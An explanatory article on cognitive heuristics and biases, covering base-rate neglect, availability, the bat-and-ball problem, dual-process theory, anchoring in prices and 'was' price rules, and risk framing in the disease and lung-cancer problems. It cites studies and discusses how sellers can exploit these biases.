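# How Heuristics and Biases Can Be Exploited to Steer Human Decisions

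## Heuristics, biases and the two kinds of thinking

A heuristic is a mental shortcut for answering a question using only a small part of the relevant information. A bias is a systematic, and therefore predictable, departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. Psychologists have studied the two together since the early 1970s because shortcuts that usually give good answers also go wrong in regular ways. Someone who can predict another person's errors can arrange a price list, a form or a message to profit from them, sometimes criminally. Exploiting a bias here means arranging or using a cue, the feature of a situation that the shortcut responds to, so that another person's predictable error serves one's own ends.

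A bias is much more useful than random error to someone trying to steer decisions, because anyone who knows which way it pushes people's judgments can plan for it. If shoppers overestimated bargains as often as they underestimated them, their mistakes would roughly cancel out, and a shop would have little to plan around.

### Shortcuts and their characteristic errors

Most of the later research descends from a short article in *Science*, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). It argued that people judge probabilities and predict values using a few simple operations, which generally serve them well but sometimes lead to severe errors. Its first illustration comes from eyesight. The more sharply a person sees an object, the closer it looks. This rule has some truth in it, since more distant things in a given scene do look more blurred. But haze blurs near things too, so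 people overestimate distances on a murky day and underestimate them on a clear one. The rule is the heuristic, sharpness is the cue, and the misjudged distances are the bias. Anyone who knows how clear the air is can predict the direction of the error.

One of the shortcuts they described is representativeness, in which people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles it. For example, a former neighbour describes Steve as shy, helpful, tidy and fond of detail, and people are asked whether he is most likely to be a farmer, a salesman, an airline pilot, a librarian or a physician. They rank the occupations by probability in the same order as they rank them by similarity to Steve, so librarian ranks high. In doing so they ignore the base rate, which is the share of each occupation in the population. There are far more farmers than librarians, and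 some farmers are shy and tidy.

Tversky and Kahneman measured how completely people ignore the base rate. Their participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Half the participants believed the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer are the odds in the pool multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both groups read the same sketches, so that factor was the same for both, and their final odds should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. Instead, the two groups gave nearly identical answers.

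The participants did understand the proportions. Without a sketch, one group answered .7 and the other .3, both correctly. Then they read about Dick, a married man of thirty who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The experimenters had written this description to give no clue about whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, yet both groups now answered .5. The irrelevant details had led them to ignore the proportions, and the same could happen wherever somebody else chooses the details.

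Availability, another shortcut in the article, is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works because people usually recall instances of large classes faster than instances of small ones. But fame also makes examples easier to recall. Participants listened to lists of well-known men and women and then judged whether each list had more men or more women. In some lists the men were more famous, in others the women, and each time participants wrongly judged the sex with the more famous names to be more numerous. Ease of search also affects these judgments. Most people think that a consonant such as *r* or *k* is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because it is much easier to search memory for words by their first letter. In fact, *r* and *k* are more often the third letter.

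Neither incentives nor expertise reliably removes such errors. Several occurred even though the experimenters had offered rewards for correct answers. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) recall the survey that began the research programme. The 84 respondents, surveyed at two professional psychology meetings in 1969, answered questions about how far to trust research results. Some had written statistics textbooks, and most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation, but they put too much faith in small samples.

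### Answering an easier question

The 1974 article gave no general definition of a heuristic, but described separate shortcuts and the errors each produced. Kahneman and Frederick later proposed that one mechanism, attribute substitution, lies behind many of them. Kahneman's Nobel lecture in economics, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), explains it. When a person is asked about a property whose value does not come readily to mind (the target attribute), they use the value of a related property that does (the heuristic attribute). They translate this value onto the scale the question calls for and give it as the answer, usually without noticing the substitution. For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may consider how quickly a few such break-ups come to mind and convert that into a percentage.

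Easy properties are often ones that people register without trying, such as similarity, familiarity, surprise, and whether a thing feels good or bad. Judging by that last property is called the affect heuristic, which Kahneman thought was probably the most important addition to the subject in decades. People can use a liking or dislike in place of an estimate of a technology's costs and benefits, or of how an industry will perform.

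One experiment tested the idea with a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent, orderly, uncreative and not much interested in people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them, after learning that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful value taken when he was at school. The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and field size had a correlation of −.65 (on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Because the evidence was weak, a careful judge should have relied on field size, which would have made the likelihood ranking run against the resemblance ranking, but the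 two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of .97.

In Linda's case, the same swap leads people to break a law of logic. The sketch describes a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. Of the people who ranked statements about her present life by probability, 89 per cent put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That order must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Of the people who ranked the same statements by resemblance, 85 per cent chose the same order, which is sensible when judging resemblance.

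Participants may have taken "probable" to mean "like her". Kahneman finds it implausible that educated people equate probability with similarity. He thinks they understand the question but answer a different one without noticing. A simpler version of the problem, with only the two critical statements to compare, gives him some support. Errors dropped sharply among people with statistical training, presumably because they saw the rule once the two statements were side by side. Errors stayed common among people without that training, so it is harder to dismiss the possibility that they took "probable" to mean "like her".

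The most telling study for exploitation is one in which the experimenters chose the easier question that people substituted for a harder one. College students were asked how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost uncorrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to .66. The researchers had changed only the order of the questions, which made dating easy to consult when students judged their overall happiness.

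### The bat and the ball

The problems about Tom and Linda involve probability, where people can argue about the right answer. An intuitive error is easier to follow in an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. The total splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is a plausible price for a ball in such a puzzle. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost a dollar more, or $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If *b* is the price of the ball, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10. So 2*b* = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

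Half of a group of Princeton students (47 of 93) got this wrong, as did 56 per cent of a larger group at the University of Michigan, and both universities are selective. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post on the puzzle, cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32 per cent of all participants answered correctly.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives several reasons to believe that 10 cents comes to mind first, even for people who end up with the right answer. Some respondents had crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents in the margin, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of others would solve the problem, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because they had nearly made the mistake themselves. Far fewer people go wrong when a banana and a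 bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more. The algebra is the same, but the numbers don't split neatly, so people calculate the answer.

Solving the puzzle thus takes an intuitive answer, a moment of doubt, and a correction, and the doubt is the hard part. Frederick notes that nearly everyone who does not answer 10 cents answers 5 cents, so catching the mistake is practically the same as solving the problem. Most people who miss the mistake can do the sum but don't see a reason to.

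Practice does not reliably prevent this error. In *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) gave people a series of bat-and-ball problems, with minimal feedback in some experiments, and most kept making the error. The few who learned seemed afterwards to reach the right answer by intuition, without needing to correct themselves.

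### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists commonly attribute the quick answer and the check on it to two kinds of thinking, System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich, two psychologists who had done much to develop the distinction, reject the popular version of it, in which System 1 is fast, unconscious and error-prone and System 2 is slow, conscious and right. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), they separate the few features that define each kind of thinking from the many that only tend to accompany it.

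They define System 1 by its autonomy. Once its trigger appears, a System 1 process runs whether or not the person wants it to, and it makes little demand on working memory, the limited capacity for holding and handling information in mind. Examples include recognising a face and reading a word in one's own language. They define System 2 by its need for working memory and by what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to hold a supposition apart from what one believes. This lets a person ask what would follow if the ball cost 10 cents without believing that it does. Deliberation, the conscious weighing of reasons for and against the options, depends on System 2.

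| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; decoupling and mental simulation |
| Usual, not necessary | Fast | Slow |
| Usual, not necessary | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Usual, not necessary | Many operations at once | One step at a time |
| Usual, not necessary | Associative | Rule-based |
| Usual, not necessary | Biased answers | Answers that meet the standard |

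In the interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich says that the great majority of what System 1 (fast thinking) produces is perfectly rational. He also says that speed doesn't reliably separate errors from right answers, because people can practise a sound rule until they apply it automatically. The few who learned the bat-and-ball problem may be an example. Slow thinking can also go wrong when people reason carefully from false rules or use the time to find arguments for what they already believed.

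Evans and Stanovich have themselves given up the word "System" in favour of "Type 1" and "Type 2", since "System 1" suggests a single mechanism and in fact covers a great many, from emotional reactions to overlearned habits. The older labels remain the familiar ones, and they do no harm so long as nobody takes them for two places in the brain. (Some psychologists deny that there are two kinds of processing at all.)

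In this account, the two kinds of thinking usually work in sequence. System 1 processing supplies a default answer, which System 2 processing then keeps or overrides. To override it, a person has to hold back the first answer and find a better one. Kahneman describes the checking as normally quite lax, and concludes that an intuitive error involves two failures, one in producing the wrong answer and one in not correcting it. Even when people do try to correct the first answer, they tend to adjust it too little.

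Some of the better evidence for the account comes from arguments in which logic and plausibility conflict. Given that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, 71 per cent of participants accepted the invalid conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10 per cent accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich people. Under time pressure, or with something else to hold in memory, people rely more on plausibility and do worse on logic. Evans and Stanovich point out that if those conditions merely made the task harder, one would expect more guessing, which would weaken the influence of plausibility too. People's greater reliance on plausibility is what one would expect if they still had a default response but no longer checked it.

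People who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. People are more likely to check their answer if they tend to question their intuitions, have high cognitive ability or know the relevant rule. Kahneman adds that checking is less effective under time pressure, during a competing task, at the wrong time of day for the person and, to his surprise, in a good mood. A seller can't change a customer's intelligence, but can set a deadline, create a distraction or a pleasant atmosphere, and make an answer feel obviously right.

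### Benign and hostile environments

If most of what System 1 produces is sound, its errors must depend partly on where people use it. Stanovich calls an environment benign when it contains cues that a shortcut can use and nobody in it adjusts their behaviour to exploit people who rely on the shortcut. An environment is hostile when the usable cues are missing or misleading, or when other agents "arrange the cues for their own advantage", as Evans and Stanovich put it. Their examples are advertisements and supermarket floors laid out to increase revenue. In a 2021 book review for Quillette, *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, Stanovich adds the example of an extended warranty on a $150 electronic device.

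The second route to hostility, in which someone else controls the cues, explains how a good shortcut becomes a weakness. Availability, or judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, is useful because people normally recall frequent things more easily. That link depends on nobody having chosen what they will remember. When someone does choose, people use the same shortcut, but what they recall easily now reflects what that person wants them to recall. The lists of famous names created a small hostile environment of this sort. Listeners judged by recall, a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory, but the experimenters had arranged which names were famous. People don't notice the difference because a planted cue comes to mind as easily as a natural one, and that ease makes the answer seem right.

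Researchers in this field deliberately build tasks in which a tempting answer is wrong, as Stanovich grants in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*. So if half of the Princeton students fail the bat-and-ball problem, it does not follow that Princeton students get half of everything wrong. Critics who stress how well shortcuts suit their natural surroundings have a fair point there. But the person who designs an order form has much the same freedom as the experimenter to make a wrong answer tempting. The laboratory error rate is therefore a reasonable first guess at how often a form could mislead customers, though customers, unlike participants, can walk away, ask a friend or come back tomorrow.

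### Accident, selection and design

A cue can come to trigger a bias by accident, by selection or by design. It happens by accident when nobody intended the effect, and by selection when somebody kept the cue because it got results, even if nobody knew why. It happens by design when somebody chose the cue to produce the effect.

The same shortcut can influence people by accident, selection or design. Tversky and Kahneman mention that a driver who passes an overturned car thinks accidents more likely for a while afterwards. The car raises the driver's estimate because it is easy to recall, but this influence is accidental, since nobody put the car there for that purpose. Suppose instead that an insurance agent happens to chat about a burglary in the next street before quoting a price, and the customer buys. The agent falls into the habit, finds that such days go well, and believes that people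 like a bit of conversation. This is selection, because the habit persists through the sales it brings in, without anyone having a theory of how it works. A second agent uses the shortcut by design, having read about availability, and prints a photograph of a burnt-out house at the top of every quotation so that fire will seem likelier than it is.

The customers of the two agents may make the same mistake and pay the same premium, so we cannot tell where a cue came from by looking at its effect. Whether its origin should affect our moral or legal judgment of the agents is a separate question.

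### Four questions for each case

Cases as different as a ticket fee and a forged email can be compared by asking the same questions about each. The first is which cue causes the error, because a warning or rule that addresses something else won't correct it. The second is what role deliberation plays. People may not deliberate, like the students who wrote down 10 cents, or they may weigh reasons that someone else selected, or notice the error but correct too little of it. The third is who gains and whether they meant to. Revenue can often show who gains, but establishing intent usually requires evidence of what people inside a firm knew and tried.

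The last question is how large the effect is. Answering it requires comparing two arrangements of the same choice and measuring the difference in a specific unit, such as dollars paid or the number of people in a hundred who chose differently. A correlation of .97 between two rankings of Tom W.'s possible careers is strong evidence about a mechanism, but it doesn't show how much more anyone would pay for a ticket.

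## An irrelevant number that moves a price

An anchor is a number that pulls a later numerical estimate towards itself. Anchoring is easy to measure because its cue and its effect are both numbers. In the best-known demonstration, from their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. The participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Everyone had watched the wheel spin, so nobody had reason to think its number was related to the answer. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

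Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out how to compare such effects across questions. They first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor, and took as their low and high anchors the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Their anchoring index then divides the gap between the two anchored groups' medians by the gap between the anchors:

index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

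For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36, so each extra point on the wheel added a little over a third of a point to the typical estimate. An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 would mean that their estimates moved with it point for point.

### Why the number sticks

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. The anchor can be a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, presumably because the first few steps give a larger number when one begins with 8 × 7. Both were far below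 the correct answer of 40,320.

In a later version of the theory, people stop adjusting at the first value that seems plausible. If so, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four experiments with 898 people and found no such effect. In one, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints set at half or twice the true length. High hints produced estimates about 1,570 km longer than low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly widen the gap. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the hurried group answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. However, time also made no difference in the other three experiments, which used different tasks and limits.

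People may also stop adjusting too early because a large adjustment feels extreme. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants were less likely to adjust by at least six units when the maximum adjustment was six than when it was fifteen. The last digit of each participant's mobile phone number determined their limit, so the limit plainly carried no information about the answer.

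The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler attributed the error to memory instead. On their account, someone who considers whether the average car costs more than $100,000 thinks of luxury cars and still has them in mind when naming a price. Consistent with this, people who were first asked whether New York City's average *annual* temperature was above or below 102°F estimated its *summer* temperature at about 82°F, the same as people given no anchor. When the question was about the summer temperature itself, estimates rose to 85.5°F. The number was the same both times, so the difference must come from what people compared it with. But other researchers have repeatedly failed to find the effects the theory predicts, and Röseler and colleagues consider it refuted.

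Under the third explanation, scale distortion, the anchor changes how large numbers seem to people but not how they picture the object. 300 metres seems short to someone who has just thought about 800 metres, so even if they picture the Eiffel Tower correctly, they will give its height as more than 300 metres. Shane Frederick, who wrote the bat-and-ball paper, and Daniel Mochon proposed this theory partly because estimating a raccoon's weight affects a later estimate of a giraffe's.

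If the theory is right, other numbers on the same scale should quickly overwrite the distortion. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people in Prague compare the sizes of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers from a simulated slot machine. They estimated each object's size only after finishing all thirteen comparisons. Twelve other questions in metres separated every anchor from its estimate, yet estimates were still about 234 metres higher with the highest possible anchor than with the lowest, an index of roughly 0.23. The number people had considered immediately beforehand had little effect. Scale distortion may still explain the raccoon and the giraffe, but it can't be the main cause of ordinary anchoring.

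The effect is much better established than any explanation of it. This matters for protecting buyers, because the obvious advice, to take more time, follows from the adjustment theory, and the experiments on time give it little support.

### Bids tied to a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for a product. They used 55 MBA students and six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they gave the most they would pay.

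The students' answers could commit them to spending real money. The experimenters used a random device to choose whether a sale would depend on a student's yes-or-no answer or stated maximum. If it depended on the maximum, they drew a price at random, and the student bought at that price if it was no higher than the maximum. Students who overstated their maximum risked paying too much, and those who understated it risked missing a purchase they wanted, so it was best to state their true maximum.

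Students with numbers in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest, depending on the product. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest. If the digits were spread evenly, the average anchors in those two groups were about $10 and $90, so a rough index can be calculated from the average bids.

| Product | Average bid, lowest fifth | Average bid, highest fifth | Rough index |
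|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.22 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.49 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.24 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.32 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.21 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.14 |

Each fifth contains only about eleven students, so the individual figures are shaky. The pattern across products is harder to dismiss.

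The students also ranked related products consistently, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Somebody who would pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine could accept or refuse it at $25, but once they accept, the better wine must be worth more than $25 to them. Their later choices are then consistent with an arbitrary first one. If this is right, whoever names the first price for an unfamiliar product also influences what people will pay for the rest of the range, and the sales will look like evidence of settled tastes.

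### Weaker results on a second try

Because the students might have had some idea what keyboards cost, Ariely and colleagues also ran experiments with something that has no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some people considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Both groups then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The averages were 39.8 cents after the low anchor and 59.6 cents after the high one, which gives an index of 0.49.

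Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated this experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The students' averages were 19.6 and 25.2 cents, an index of 0.14 and a gap that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). The gap appeared only when the researchers capped very high answers at just over 100 cents, as the original study had done.

Maniadis and colleagues used the result to argue that a single surprising finding is much weaker evidence than one that has been replicated. As an illustration, suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, that experiments detect true effects 80 per cent of the time, and that they give a false positive 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. Of 1,000 hypotheses, the 100 true ones yield 80 positive results and the 900 false ones yield 45. A positive result is therefore right in 80 of 125 cases, or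 64 per cent. If a second, independent experiment is also positive, the chance that the hypothesis is true rises to about 97 per cent.

In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected that the Bologna experiment hadn't contradicted the original finding. Nearly half of its participants' valuations were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down, and the results were too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a fairly large one. They are right that the Bologna data cannot show that the original effect was false, though the data do make its size doubtful. The original data from the noise experiment no longer exist.

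Experiments with ordinary goods have had mixed results. Uri reruns the social security experiment with students every year, and the post reports a successful example involving tickets to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, cites experiments by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues that found a small anchoring effect on the prices of goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the evidence on preferences as inconsistent, whereas the classic estimation tasks replicated well in the large Many Labs studies.

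Pooling the studies helps to explain the disagreement. Maniadis took part in a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, which found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers judgments of every kind and 2,601 measured effects, found a large one: high and low anchors moved answers apart by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, and the effect remained large after a correction for unpublished failures. In both analyses random numbers had less influence than other anchors. (They disagree about money. The larger one found weaker anchoring when people had incentives, while the one on prices found no clear difference.)

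Shops can benefit from this effect. Social security digits make a striking experiment because they are obviously irrelevant to the price, but sellers can use numbers that look relevant.

### What a listing price deserves

The listing price of a house looks very relevant to its value. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) took estate agents and students round a real house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them the same information about it except for the listing price, which was $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. The agents valued the house at $67,811 on average after the low price and $75,190 after the high one, an anchoring index of 0.41. The students' index was 0.48, so professional experience gave the agents very little protection. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study, reports an index of 0.67 for agents.

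In an apparent retelling of the 1987 experiment, interest.co.nz reports that 81 per cent of the agents denied that the listing price had influenced them at all, compared with 63 per cent of the others.

Does an index of 0.41 show that the agents made a mistake? With the wheel of fortune the question hardly arises, because a random number deserves no weight and anything above zero is error. A listing price usually reflects something the owner or their agent knows. Suppose a buyer's own valuation and the listing price are both unbiased but imprecise, with independent errors. The best estimate is an average of the two, and the right weight for the listing price is

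weight = (own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (listing error)²]

where "error" means the typical size of the miss. If both typically miss by $10,000, the listing price deserves a weight of 0.5. If it typically misses by $20,000, it deserves 0.2. The index measures the weight that people actually give the number, so it shows a bias only when compared with the weight the number deserves.

By that standard, the agents' valuations may have been sensible for a normal listing, but they went wrong here because the experimenters had made up the price. The agents' denials are more worrying, because people who believe they are ignoring a number have no reason to check where it came from.

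An anchor is reasonable evidence of value when the person who set it knew something about the value and had something to lose by getting it wrong. An owner who asks too much for a house may wait months for a buyer. Sales data suggest that this risk limits how much sellers can gain from a high anchor. In more than 14,000 home sales, higher starting prices were associated with higher selling prices, but overpricing by 10 to 20 per cent added only $117 to $163 to the price of the average home. A valuation on paper is much easier to influence than a sale, where the buyer can compare other houses and has a lot of money at stake.

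### "Was" prices and the 30-day rule

A seller can easily invent a number that looks like evidence of what a product is worth. In bargaining experiments, an opening offer of €121.63 had a stronger anchoring effect than one of €125, which in turn had a stronger effect than €120, perhaps because an exact figure looks like the result of a calculation. The number can also be the price of another product. Time reports that the kitchenware chain Williams-Sonoma had trouble selling a $275 bread machine until it also offered a more expensive model. This is an anecdote without a control group, and the more expensive machine may have helped in other ways, such as by making the first look like a sensible middle choice.

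The most direct method is to print a higher "was" price next to the current one. An honest former price is useful evidence of what the shop thought it could charge and perhaps of what other customers paid. A shop that invents one takes advantage of that credibility. Joel Urbany, William Bearden and Dan Weilbaker (1988) showed people television advertisements with plausible and exaggerated reference prices. Even the exaggerated prices made the offer seem better value, although viewers were sceptical of them. More recently, Donald Ngwe studied a fashion retailer's sales and found that higher fictitious list prices made customers more likely to buy at the same real price.

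Under American federal guidance, a former price is genuine if the seller openly offered the product at that price, in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period. Enforcing this means arguing about good faith and what counts as substantial. The European Union chose a mechanical test. Since May 2022, a shop that announces a price reduction on goods has had to state, as the earlier price, the lowest price it charged during at least the previous 30 days.

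Suppose a jacket costs €80 for three weeks. The shop raises the price to €120 for a week and then advertises "was €120, now €80". The lowest price in the preceding 30 days was €80, so the shop has no reduction to announce. In 2024, in a case against the supermarket chain Aldi Süd, the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop must also calculate any advertised percentage reduction from the 30-day low. It may not print that low in small type while basing the percentage on a higher recent price.

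The rule allows the anchor but tries to make it a price worth relying on. Buyers can then use the "was" price as a shortcut without having to detect a trick, which most people could not do, judging by the estate agents. But member states may make exceptions for perishable goods, new products and reductions that deepen in steps. A shop can also charge €120 for a full month, sell few jackets, and then truthfully advertise a reduction. Comparisons with the manufacturer's recommended price fall outside the rule because they don't announce a cut in the shop's own price, so only the general ban on misleading practices applies to them.

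## The same risk described as survival or as death

Someone can steer people's decisions using only true statements, by choosing among equivalent descriptions. Each description is a frame, and a framing effect is a difference in judgement or choice that comes from the frame alone. In a 1988 experiment by Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth, people rated minced beef more highly when it was described as "75% lean" than when it was described as "25% fat".

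The most famous example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. They were told to treat the estimated consequences as exact. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

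| Programme | Consequences | Expected survivors | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves 200 people | 200 | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | ⅓ × 600 + ⅔ × 0 = 200 | 28% |
| C | 400 people die | 600 − 400 = 200 | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | ⅓ × 600 + ⅔ × 0 = 200 | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble. Someone may reasonably prefer either the sure programme or the gamble, but the wording seems a poor reason to switch. Yet support for the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points when it was described by deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

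Later studies confirm the effect but put it at about half that size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63 per cent of participants chose the sure option when it meant saving lives or money and 41 per cent when it meant losing them. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied almost everything else about the problem, including the probabilities, the numbers at stake and whether the disease threatened people, animals or crops, and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points. The effect also appeared in the Many Labs replications and in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. Correcting for unpublished studies that failed to find the effect did not shrink it.

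Some changes of wording have less effect. Health campaigns can stress either the benefits of a check-up or the dangers of missing one, and Kühberger finds little consistent evidence that the choice matters. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies, frames for food, such as "lean" and "fat", strongly affected people's attitudes but had almost no effect on their intentions. A label that makes beef seem better may therefore do little to increase sales.

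### Gains, losses and the value function

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, offers an explanation. It holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, whether the money is coming in or going out. Losses also weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. In a later version of the theory, the value *v* of an outcome *x* is

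*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are typical estimates from gambles for money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration. In the "saved" version, the reference point is that everyone dies, so survivors count as gains. In the "die" version, it is that everyone lives, so deaths count as losses.

| Frame | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Preferred |
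|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8 | Sure option |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5 | ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −417.7 | Gamble |

Saving 600 people instead of 200 triples the number of survivors but makes the outcome only about 2.6 times as valuable, so a one-third chance of it is worth less than 200 survivors for certain. Among losses the same flattening favours the gamble, because 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. The factor of 2.25 plays no part in the reversal, since it multiplies both losses equally. (The calculation leaves out the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, which Tversky and Kahneman thought pushed in the same direction.)

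In the standard problem, the gamble is described with both of its possible outcomes, while the sure option mentions only the 200 people saved or the 400 who die. Kühberger found that the framing effect disappears when the sure option reads "200 people saved and 400 people not saved". It also disappears when the gamble no longer mentions the two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The theory has trouble explaining this second result, because that part of the gamble has a value of zero in the calculation above and removing it should change nothing.

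David Mandel found a smaller effect when the problem said "exactly 200" instead of "200". This could be because people read "200" as "at least 200", which would make the sure option better in the first version than in the second. But a replication on Data Colada, with about two and a half times as many people, found a strong effect even with "exactly".

### Surgery or radiation

Doctors have to describe risks like these to patients. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw the results of each treatment as the number of people who lived, and others as the number who died. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, by Tversky and Kahneman, gives the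 figures.

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

When they read about survival, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent when they read about deaths. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians and business students with statistical training as among patients. According to *Puzzle*, a brief online retelling, 84 per cent of the doctors chose surgery after reading that 90 per cent of patients survived the first month, and 50 per cent chose it after reading that 10 per cent died.

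*Numbers do not add up* points out that surgery, the riskier treatment in the short run, gained support when the figures described survival. This seems to contradict the disease problem, but the value function can accommodate it because radiation's great attraction is that nobody dies during treatment. The difference between 90 and 100 survivors is far from the reference point, where the curve is flat, and is worth about 5.1 on the formula above. The difference between ten deaths and none is right next to the reference point and is worth about 17.1. Surgery's advantage after five years also grows when the figures describe deaths, but only from about 7.1 to 14.2.

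Describing a risk in terms of survival does not always make people cautious. Anyone who wants to steer a patient has to work out which difference between the treatments a wording will magnify, and which treatment that difference favours.

### What a choice of words reveals

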